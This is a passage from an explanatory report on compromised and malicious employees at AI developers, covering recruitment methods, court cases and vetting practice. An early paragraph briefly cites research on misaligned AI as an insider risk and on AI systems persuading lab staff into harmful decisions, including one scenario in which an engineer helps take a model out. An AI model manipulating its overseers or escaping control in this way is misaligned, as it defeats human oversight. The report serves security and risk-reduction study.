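# Compromised employees in AI development: safe reporting, HR practice and engineering safeguards

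## What is a compromised employee, and what harm could one do at an AI company?

A compromised employee is someone with authorised access to an organisation whom an outside party can direct or pressure through money, blackmail, threats, loyalty or deception. Intelligence services, armed forces, banks and defence contractors have dealt with the problem for generations, because they give people access to things that others will use money or threats to obtain. Companies that develop advanced AI models now face it too. Some of their staff can access files that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who copies those files can use them for a small fraction of that sum.

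An employer can respond by vetting people before and after hiring them, making it safe for them to report trouble, and treating them sensibly when they do. It can also build its systems so that no single person, honest or not, can do much damage.

### Careless, self-motivated and compromised insiders

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors. The word implies no guilt. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what the AI field can learn from personnel security, uses it more narrowly, for someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider sense suits employers better, because they have to plan for everyone with access before anyone has betrayed their trust. Insider risk is the risk that comes with giving people that access, and it does not require malice. The US National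 Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), covers harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly".

Martin and Mercer compare known cases on several scales, two of which help distinguish compromised employees from other insiders. Intentionality is whether the person knows the act is illicit, and external influence is whether someone outside manipulates, directs or coerces them. A careless insider, such as an engineer who leaves a password in public code, intends no harm. A self-motivated insider acts on purpose for private reasons, such as a grievance, greed or a political conviction. A compromised employee acts, or could be made to act, for somebody else.

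The distinction is not sharp, since a person who sells one document out of greed has given the buyer something to use as blackmail. It still matters in practice, because a person under coercion may badly want to stop but see no safe way to do so. The definition also means that someone can be compromised before doing anything wrong.

According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned after they joined, and fewer joined with hostile plans. That finding includes only cases that were discovered, and a well-prepared infiltrator is the least likely to be discovered.

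AI agents now have access much like an employee's, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should manage models in sensitive roles as an insider risk. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) discusses AI systems that talk laboratory staff into harmful decisions. In one scenario, a lead security engineer helps take a model out of the company.

### From a private debt to acting for someone else

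In a study of how to protect AI models, the US research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal one. Five of them work through people: bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself approves. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, described bribery as a slower process than the one employers tend to picture, in which a stranger offers a large sum for a single betrayal.

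This invented case follows his account. Tom trains models, owes $30,000 to a betting site and has told nobody at work about the debt. A market research firm pays him $400 for an hour's call about trends in AI hardware, all of it public knowledge. Later calls cover things his employer would not publish but that hardly count as secrets, such as the size of his team and which project is running late. Then the caller asks for an internal slide deck and pays more for it, and Tom's debt shrinks. When the caller finally asks for a protected file, Tom refuses. The caller then lists the payment records, recordings and slides he already has, and says the firm works for a foreign intelligence service.

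By this point the debt hardly matters. The caller's hold over Tom is now the record of Tom's earlier favours, which the caller created himself. Nevo argues that a recruiter can start with nothing to use against a person and create it along the way. Coming forward has also become harder at every step. In the first week Tom could have told his employer about the debt and faced some embarrassment. After the slide deck he would have to confess to a breach that might end his career. If his employer is known to dismiss everyone who confesses, that gives the caller more power over him.

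Nevo also describes recruiters who, instead of offering money, build a story around what the target already believes. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open might help someone posing as a journalist and believe it was the right thing to do. How often any of this happens to AI staff is unknown. Nevo says there is far less open research on human recruitment than on cybersecurity, and that both sides prefer to keep cases quiet.

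### What an insider at an AI company can reach

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the asset that gets the most attention. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of a leading model filled terabytes of storage, and noted that most people who work with a model never need to read the raw files. This makes it easier for a company to keep the weights in a few places and watch for large transfers.

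Training code and data are harder to confine. A model's architecture, its structure before training begins, contains much less information than the weights, and many engineers need to know it. One of them could memorize it and take it out of the building. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, suggests that code and technical documents also have a market.

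Research ideas are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines them as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Yet a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on. The experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

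Developers also have models that the public never sees. A helpful-only model is an internal version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Developers have good reason to keep such versions, since they show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's use of a helpful-only version of its Mythos Preview model in a trial of how much AI assistance helps people write virology protocols. Even with its safeguards in place, an internal model may be much more capable than anything on sale. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

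Live deployment settings are the filters, standing instructions and monitoring applied to the model the public uses. An insider with the right permissions could weaken these settings to change how the model responds to users without altering its weights.

### Theft, sabotage and misuse

In their guide, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney and colleagues name three harms from insiders at AI companies. Each differs from ordinary corporate data theft, in which a rival obtains a customer list or a design and the company loses money, but the rival still has to build the product.

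A compromised employee could steal a model's weights by exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of an organisation without permission. The thief would get a trained model without paying to train it. RAND cited 2024 figures of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once someone has the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing requests. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, and RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked permanently.

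Nevo thinks stolen weights lose some of their value to commercial or national competitors when the next generation of models arrives, though the theft could still save the thief years. He doesn't think this applies to someone who wants to do harm, because a model capable of something terrible stays capable of it after a better one appears.

**Sabotage of development.** An insider could do harm without taking anything out of the company, by poisoning training data, corrupting the code that trains a model, or tampering with the tests meant to reveal dangerous behaviour. Security tools that look for outgoing files would miss this. Delaney and colleagues add that the damage could compound, since companies use current models to help produce later ones, and that it may be difficult to detect. They are describing a risk rather than recorded incidents.

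**Direct misuse.** An insider can use the model to cause harm without copying or altering it, for instance by preparing a large cyberattack or working on a biological weapon. The requests may not look odd, because some employees ask models dangerous questions as part of their job. Delaney and colleagues would measure this risk by how much an internal model adds to what public models offer. By that measure, the danger is greatest when an unreleased model is far more capable than public ones or lacks the usual refusals.

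In all three cases, many of the people harmed would be neither the company's owners nor its customers. A company that spends on safeguards only up to the value of its own potential losses will therefore spend too little.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Means is the person's ability to cause the harm and conceal it, including any help the company's own models give. Motive is the person's inclination to do it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected despite access rules, monitoring and other safeguards.

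When an employee is compromised, the means, motive and opportunity for harm can come from different people. An outsider can supply the skills and tools and create the motive by paying or threatening the employee, who provides the access. A company has little control over the outsider's skills, so most of what it can do affects motive or opportunity.

Vetting checks a person's background and vulnerabilities before and during access. Like much of HR's work on debt, grievance and distress, it deals with motive. A self-report is an employee's disclosure of their own offence, mistake, debt, contact or coercion. It can remove a blackmailer's leverage, which depends on secrecy. Employees are more likely to self-report under non-punitive reporting, a rule that the employer will not use a timely, truthful report to punish the reporter, within stated limits. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing by colleagues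 or the organisation, either internally or to an outside body. An insider risk programme coordinates security, HR and legal staff so that these reports reach people who can act on them.

Delaney and colleagues include confidential channels for staff who believe someone is targeting them in the "opportunity" category, alongside training against manipulation. That is reasonable, because an early report lets the company close off access. But in a case like Tom's, the channel matters mainly because it gives him an alternative to obeying.

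Engineering safeguards limit the opportunity to do harm. Least privilege gives each person only the access that their current work needs. Two-party authorisation blocks a sensitive action until a second authorised person approves it. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Nevo uses a simple calculation to show why access matters so much. If 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. He chose the 98 per cent for illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but it shows how quickly small doubts about individuals add up.

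A company needs both safe reporting and technical limits. An agent placed by a foreign intelligence service will not report himself, however lenient the policy, so only limits on his access will restrain him. But limits on data leaving the company's systems won't stop an engineer from describing a research idea over dinner.

### RAND's security levels and the hardest case

An AI company needs stronger defences against some attackers than others. RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each including the measures of the levels below it.

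| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training only |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat programme; several people must approve sensitive access |
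| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Advanced insider threat programme; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND says only that a system at SL5 could "plausibly" stop such operations, which is a weaker claim than the table's heading makes. It also judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn its top level into a standard for data centres, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts insider security as part of SL5 in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

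An employee who works with a state doesn't fit neatly into RAND's scale. RAND puts the disgruntled employee at SL3, but a recruit combines an insider's access with the tools, money and patience of an intelligence service, and defending against a state takes SL4 or SL5. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that sophisticated insiders were out of scope for ASL-3, one of the company's own tiers of safeguards.

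Expert opinion is a weak guide at this end of the scale. RAND's interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but only two of the 32 were insider-threat specialists. They disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

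## How have insiders at technology companies been recruited and caught?

Court records are better evidence than expert opinion about how insiders behave, though few cases reach court. Five sets of cases at technology companies have enough public records to compare. The two at AI developers are Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google and the alleged bugging of a conference room at OpenAI. The other three involve Twitter, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the many companies that unknowingly hired North Korean workers. Recruitment is easier to study in these three because an outside party clearly directed the insiders.

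### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the supercomputers it uses to train large AI models. The work gave him access to confidential documents about the company's own AI chips, the hardware that links them, and the software that makes thousands of them run as one machine. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023.

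Accounts of how much he took differ because they use different measures. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that the first indictment alleged more than 500 confidential files, a later one alleged more than 1,000 unique files, and the evidence at trial involved more than 2,000 pages. The documents explained how to build and run the machines that train models, and the charges did not concern model weights.

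Ding stood to gain the most from the copying. Around June 2022, after it had begun, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts that he visited the company late that year and took part in investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan advertised experience with Google's platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade" it. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

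About 19 months passed between the first upload and the discovery. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Officials then reviewed surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge, which made it look as though he was in the office while he was in China.

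According to the 2024 indictment, Google had already noticed an upload in early December, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google searched his older network activity only after it learned about the conference, and it found a year of uploads.

Google told the FBI within days, and agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, according to The Wire China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage, leaving only the theft convictions. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would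 benefit. The judge wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him, but reports differ on the amount. Business Today gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

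On this record, Ding acted on his own initiative. He began copying before any known offer, so a channel for reporting bribes would have given him nothing to report. A duty to declare outside jobs did not stop him either, because he did not disclose them.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty, and what follows is mostly the prosecution's account.

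Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. He could, however, enter the building and use OpenAI's internal tools. Prosecutors say he asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars, and where executives met outside partners. They also say someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build and conceal a recorder.

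OpenAI found the device during a routine check. The room had no security camera when someone planted the device, but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). In another room, staff found an unattended bag containing his wallet, his identification and a similar device. OpenAI said it had used its own models to examine the recorder and work out who had planted it. The company dismissed him on the day of his arrest, nine days after finding the device. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

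The original complaint suggested that the device had been in place for about two days, but prosecutors said in a November filing that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. At least one was between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

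Nobody has established who, if anyone, was meant to receive the recordings. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi communications minister in August and September, and searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with the minister's department and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. They also cite one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his family, and a later flight that a member of the Saudi military booked for his wife and son. The defence says that the man who booked the flight is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem, ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reports. These contacts are consistent with recruitment, but also with Alfozan's position as the company's only Saudi employee and his public role linking Silicon Valley and the kingdom.

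The prosecution has not charged him with spying. In November it told the court that it was "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the next hearing, a prosecutor said that the engineer's computer did hold trade-secret material. His lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" before the court for now. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the single charge, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

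Whatever the verdict, strict controls on model weights would have made no difference to a microphone in a meeting room.

### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

Unlike the two AI cases, the Twitter case involved a proven payment from a foreign official to an employee. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a Saudi intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes a plot to take private information from users' accounts and pass it to Saudi officials. Such information could help a government identify anonymous critics.

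Abouammo managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa. Dealing with prominent Saudis was part of his job, so the first meetings would have looked like good client service to a colleague. At a meeting in London in December 2014, a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch. He later received at least $200,000 through a bank account in Lebanon.

Alzabarah was an engineer who kept Twitter's systems running. His job gave him technical access to user data but no reason to look up individual users. According to the criminal complaint, he accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. Prosecutors suggested that he hoped for a secure job in return.

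Twitter confronted Alzabarah in early December 2015, just over six months after the alleged searches began. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had alerted the company. Twitter suspended him and took his laptop, and the next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family, out of reach of the US courts. Abouammo had already left the company. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of related offences, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing.

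### Bribed support contractors at Coinbase

Criminals paid much smaller bribes at Coinbase. In a May 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the exchange said that an outsider appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in overseas support roles to collect customer information. These workers could see names, addresses, identity documents and account balances, which they needed to answer customers' questions, but they had no access to passwords or customers' funds. The buyers wanted the data so they could impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency.

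Reuters later reported that a worker at an Indian site of TaskUs, a US outsourcing company, had been seen photographing her work screen with a personal phone. Customers suing over the breach allege that the buyers paid about $200 a photograph, while Coinbase estimated its own costs for repayments and repairs at $180 million to $400 million.

Coinbase told state regulators that the breach occurred on 26 December 2024, was discovered on 11 May 2025 and affected 69,461 people. The company said its monitoring had already caught individual workers opening records without a business reason in the months before the discovery, and that it had dismissed them. It recognised these incidents as parts of a single campaign when an extortionist emailed a demand for $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests. In December 2025 its chief executive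 announced that Indian police had arrested a former support agent.

The Coinbase case gives AI companies a reason to look for compromised insiders outside their engineering teams as well. The criminals succeeded without the help of Coinbase's engineers, who may have been hard to bribe.

### North Korean workers under false identities

The Coinbase workers already had access when they were recruited. North Korea has instead placed its own people in foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. These workers often do the job competently, but most of their wages go to the state, and some use their access to steal data or extort their employer.

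The scheme usually needs help from someone in the employer's country. Christina Chapman, an American, received company laptops at her home in Arizona and kept them running so that workers abroad could appear to be in the United States. The Justice Department said her part of the operation lasted from 2020 to 2023, used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 US companies and earned more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison in July 2025. In a separate case that summer, prosecutors alleged that a worker gained access to export-controlled technical files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

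Insiders are sometimes caught quickly. In 2024 KnowBe4, a US security training company, hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. His work laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The company's security software raised an alert, and staff isolated the machine within the hour. He was caught because he attacked at once, and a worker who had simply done the job might have gone undetected for much longer.

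### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access used | Inducement | Time to detection | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Technical documents needed for his job | Own business and a senior post; no proven recruiter | About 19 months | Conference appearance in Beijing |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Office building and internal tools | Unknown | Days to several weeks | Routine room check |
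| Abouammo, Twitter | User data and official contacts | Watch and at least $200,000 | After he had left the company | Federal investigation |
| Alzabarah, Twitter (alleged) | Technical access to user data | Possibly a job | About six months | Reported intelligence tip |
| Support staff, Coinbase | Customer records | Cash | Up to four and a half months | Monitoring, then an extortion email |
| North Korean workers | Remote jobs under false names | Direction by their own state | Under an hour at KnowBe4; up to three years in Chapman's scheme | Malware alert; federal investigation |

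Most of these cases involved money or advancement, but in different ways. At Coinbase, people who may never have known the buyer provided a simple service for cash. At Twitter, an official gave Abouammo a gift within an existing professional relationship and larger payments came later, which is close to the gradual recruitment that Nevo described. Ding wanted a company of his own. A programme that looked only for employees in debt would have been poorly suited to detecting him, and perhaps Alzabarah.

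Coercion is clearest among the North Korean workers. According to US government guidance from 2022, the state withholds up to 90 per cent of its overseas workers' wages and keeps many of them under close surveillance. Because the government already controls these workers before they apply for a job, an employer has little chance of offering them a way out. None of the other cases involves proven blackmail.

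There is little evidence of ideological motives in these cases. National loyalty may have influenced the Saudi employees, but no court has found that it did, and a shared nationality is weak evidence of a motive. Loyalty is also harder to prove than to suspect. In the Ding case, prosecutors had his application to a Chinese government-backed talent programme and persuaded a jury, but the judge found the evidence insufficient.

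Much of this conduct was hard to spot because the insiders had authorised access and their first steps looked like ordinary work. Support staff open customer records all day, and Google engineers read the company's technical documents. Something outside that routine, such as a public speech or a demand for money, usually exposed the insiders. Monitoring also helped, since Google noticed an upload and Coinbase noticed unnecessary searches, but each company at first dealt with a single incident and missed the larger pattern.

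The cases all concern information or wages, and none involved tampering with a model. The known incidents of tampering, at ByteDance and xAI, had no known outside recruiter.

### The cases that stay hidden

All these cases became public after someone noticed the conduct and traced it to a person, and the employer told the authorities or its customers. In most cases, prosecutors also decided that they could prove a crime. An insider who copied a few files, never boasted about them and left for an ordinary job might never be noticed, reported or prosecuted.

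Ding was unusually visible. He marketed his experience with Google's systems to investors while still employed there. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, but "not quite as blatantly". Ding still went undiscovered for 19 months, so a more careful thief might take longer to discover. The average detection time in the table will also be too short, because it leaves out everyone who remains undiscovered.

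Prosecutors' priorities also affect which cases become public. The Ding case was coordinated through a US task force set up to keep critical technology from authoritarian governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025). An engineer who takes secrets to a domestic rival is more likely to face a civil suit or a private settlement. The prominence of Chinese, Saudi and North Korean cases therefore does not show what share of insiders works for those countries, and it gives employers no basis for treating nationality as evidence of guilt.

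The same filters could hide blackmail more than bribery. A bribe leaves bank records, while a threat may leave only a conversation that both people want to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders bribe 50 employees and blackmail another 50, and investigators expose 40 per cent of the bribes but 10 per cent of the blackmail. The public would see 20 bribery cases and five blackmail cases, and might conclude that bribery was four times as common.

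Proven cases of AI staff being blackmailed are scarce in the public record. This may be because blackmail is rare, or because victims comply, resign or settle the matter quietly. Refusals also go unrecorded unless the target speaks up. The attempts to recruit a Tesla employee in 2020 and a BBC reporter in 2025 became public because both men reported them. Individual cases can show that a recruitment method works and how one employer missed it, but not how often AI employees face bribes or threats.

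## Can vetting and monitoring identify a compromised employee?

Vetting and monitoring can show an employer who deserves a closer look, but they cannot reliably identify a compromised employee. Such employees are rare, and many honest colleagues also have debts, foreign relatives, grievances and odd working hours. Governments have long used these methods, but Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature compared with cybersecurity and say many of its customs and processes have only a limited basis in research.

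### The critical path to a hostile act

The critical-path model is a widely used account of how an employee becomes dangerous. Shaw and Sellers presented it in a CIA journal in 2015, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. They drew on studies and case reports of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence, and found four elements that tended to appear in the same order.

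The path starts with predispositions, which a person brings to the job. They include medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or criminal interests. John Walker, who later sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, was arrested for burglary in 1955 and enlisted after a judge let him choose between the military and jail.

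Stressors come next. They are changes at home, at work or in a person's finances that take effort to cope with, and some are welcome. Everyone has them, but Shaw and Sellers argue that they affect already vulnerable people most. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian who spied, lost his mother suddenly. About a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer, and she died after roughly three years of illness. He said he did most of his spying during those three years.

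Some people under strain start to behave in ways that colleagues can see, such as arguing with coworkers, missing work, breaking security rules or traveling abroad without reporting it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, hacked into his supervisor's computer.

The last element is the employer's response. Managers may overlook the signs, investigate them badly, or react so harshly that they make matters worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. He hacked the company several years later and, once caught, blamed the rude and humiliating way its security staff had treated him. He had reason to blame somebody else, but the same article cites a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of the sabotage of critical infrastructure computer systems.

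According to Shaw and Sellers, risk rises as these elements accumulate, very few employees ever show all four, and a sensible intervention can lead a person off the path. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw has since added "crime scripts", the typical steps insiders take to prepare and carry out an act.

The model only partly fits Tom, the engineer in the invented case above. His gambling debt is a stressor, and his undeclared paid calls are concerning behaviour. But he makes the calls from home and does his job well, so his manager has nothing to notice until the caller has leverage over him.

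### What studies of caught spies can show

In support of the model, Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. Nine drank more after they began spying, which suggests that spying contributed to their drinking. Shaw and Sellers also cite a finding that 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review or a conflict with a colleague, before they first communicated with a foreign government. By the time they handed over protected information, the share was 92 per cent.

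Money worries contributed to several well-known cases, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow. Ames also drank heavily, and his record of alcohol-related violations began before he joined the agency. Spies like him rarely have a single motive, and the one they give after arrest may not be the one that mattered at the start.

These numbers measure how common a trait is among spies, but an employer needs to know how common spying is among people with the trait. Most people who work for several years will get a disappointing review or fall out with somebody. Without matching numbers for colleagues who stayed loyal, an employer can't tell whether the 78 per cent is strong evidence or almost none. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to harm their employer.

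Like the court cases, the studies cover only people who were caught. An employee who drinks, argues and breaks rules attracts attention for those reasons alone, so troubled people are probably overrepresented in the known cases. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, calls the critical path a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model and says this limits its value to policymakers. It wrote this in a report on whether the department should psychologically screen more applicants.

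Shaw and Sellers go too far when they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That may be true of many people who volunteer to spy, but it is harder to believe of an engineer whose relatives a foreign government has threatened, or of someone who thinks he is helping a journalist. Their model is most useful as a reminder to managers that a colleague in visible trouble needs attention, and that a clumsy reaction can do harm.

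### What background checks cover

A standard commercial check covers criminal records and past employment but cannot reveal financial pressure, contact with a foreign intelligence service or susceptibility to coercion, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Such a check also relies on the applicant being who he claims to be, which was not the case when KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker who used a stolen identity.

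A US security clearance goes much further. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants, divide the process into six steps:

1. An agency or contractor makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the applicant, who cannot apply alone.
2. The applicant completes a detailed questionnaire and usually gives fingerprints.
3. The agency checks identity, citizenship, credit and law enforcement databases, and may grant temporary access.
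4. An investigator verifies the answers and interviews references and often the applicant.
5. A trained official called an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible.
6. The agency enrols the person in continuous vetting.

The investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Some agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination. The adjudicator then applies the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which set common standards for the whole government, and reaches a judgement about risk rather than a score. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a problem that another would not.

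Until recently, people with clearances were reinvestigated every five to ten years. Those long gaps were a serious weakness if most insiders turn after they join. Continuous vetting fills the gaps with automated checks in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and agency-specific information. All US government employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled, with more checks for riskier positions.

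According to Route Fifty (2019), the Defense Department ran these checks on 3,370 employees in a pilot and found that 21.7 per cent had not reported damaging information that had arisen since their last review. For 3 per cent, about 100 people, the information was serious enough to suspend or revoke a clearance. The pilot shows that automated checks uncover problems that employees don't report, but it is much weaker evidence that they find spies, since people can lose a clearance over debts or a criminal charge unrelated to a foreign power.

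The government now wants to speed up the process with AI. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most US background investigations, told a June conference that AI could cut parts of a review from "months to hours", Defense One (2026) reported. He described tools that make very small decisions and pass the results to a human. Faster reviews would help with the backlog of routine cases, but they would not give investigators new facts about a private conversation or a threat against someone's family.

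### Tiered vetting for AI companies

AI companies cannot grant clearances, but they can imitate parts of the clearance system. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes that a company assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The standard outlines the levels, and a separate framework document defines them in detail.

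| Level | Role or access | Screening and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Disclosure form; new screening every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Between SenL-1 and SenL-3 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Between SenL-2 and SenL-4 | Disclosure form; closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
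| SenL-4 | Between SenL-3 and SenL-5 | Adds interviews with the person and references | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-party authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | As SenL-4, with new screening every 13 months and intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances complete. A company can ask the same questions, but it cannot check the answers against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether any company could reach SL5 without government help. They also have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

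It makes sense to vet employees more thoroughly the more access they have. A company that asks every employee for a full financial history collects a lot of information that could be used to blackmail them, mostly about people who cannot access the model weights. It then has to protect that information from the same foreign intelligence services it is worried about.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government either extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or run tailored investigations, for example into foreign intelligence ties, without granting a formal clearance. The leaders they consulted ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place it among the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues support it with the cases of the North Korean workers and Linwei Ding. Better identity checks would help against workers like the North Koreans, but Ding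 began copying files about three years after Google hired him in 2019, so a more thorough check at hiring might have found nothing.

A US national security memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* supports this and recommends matching the checks to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also be asked about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would go through a process close to a security clearance.

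### Legal limits on private employers

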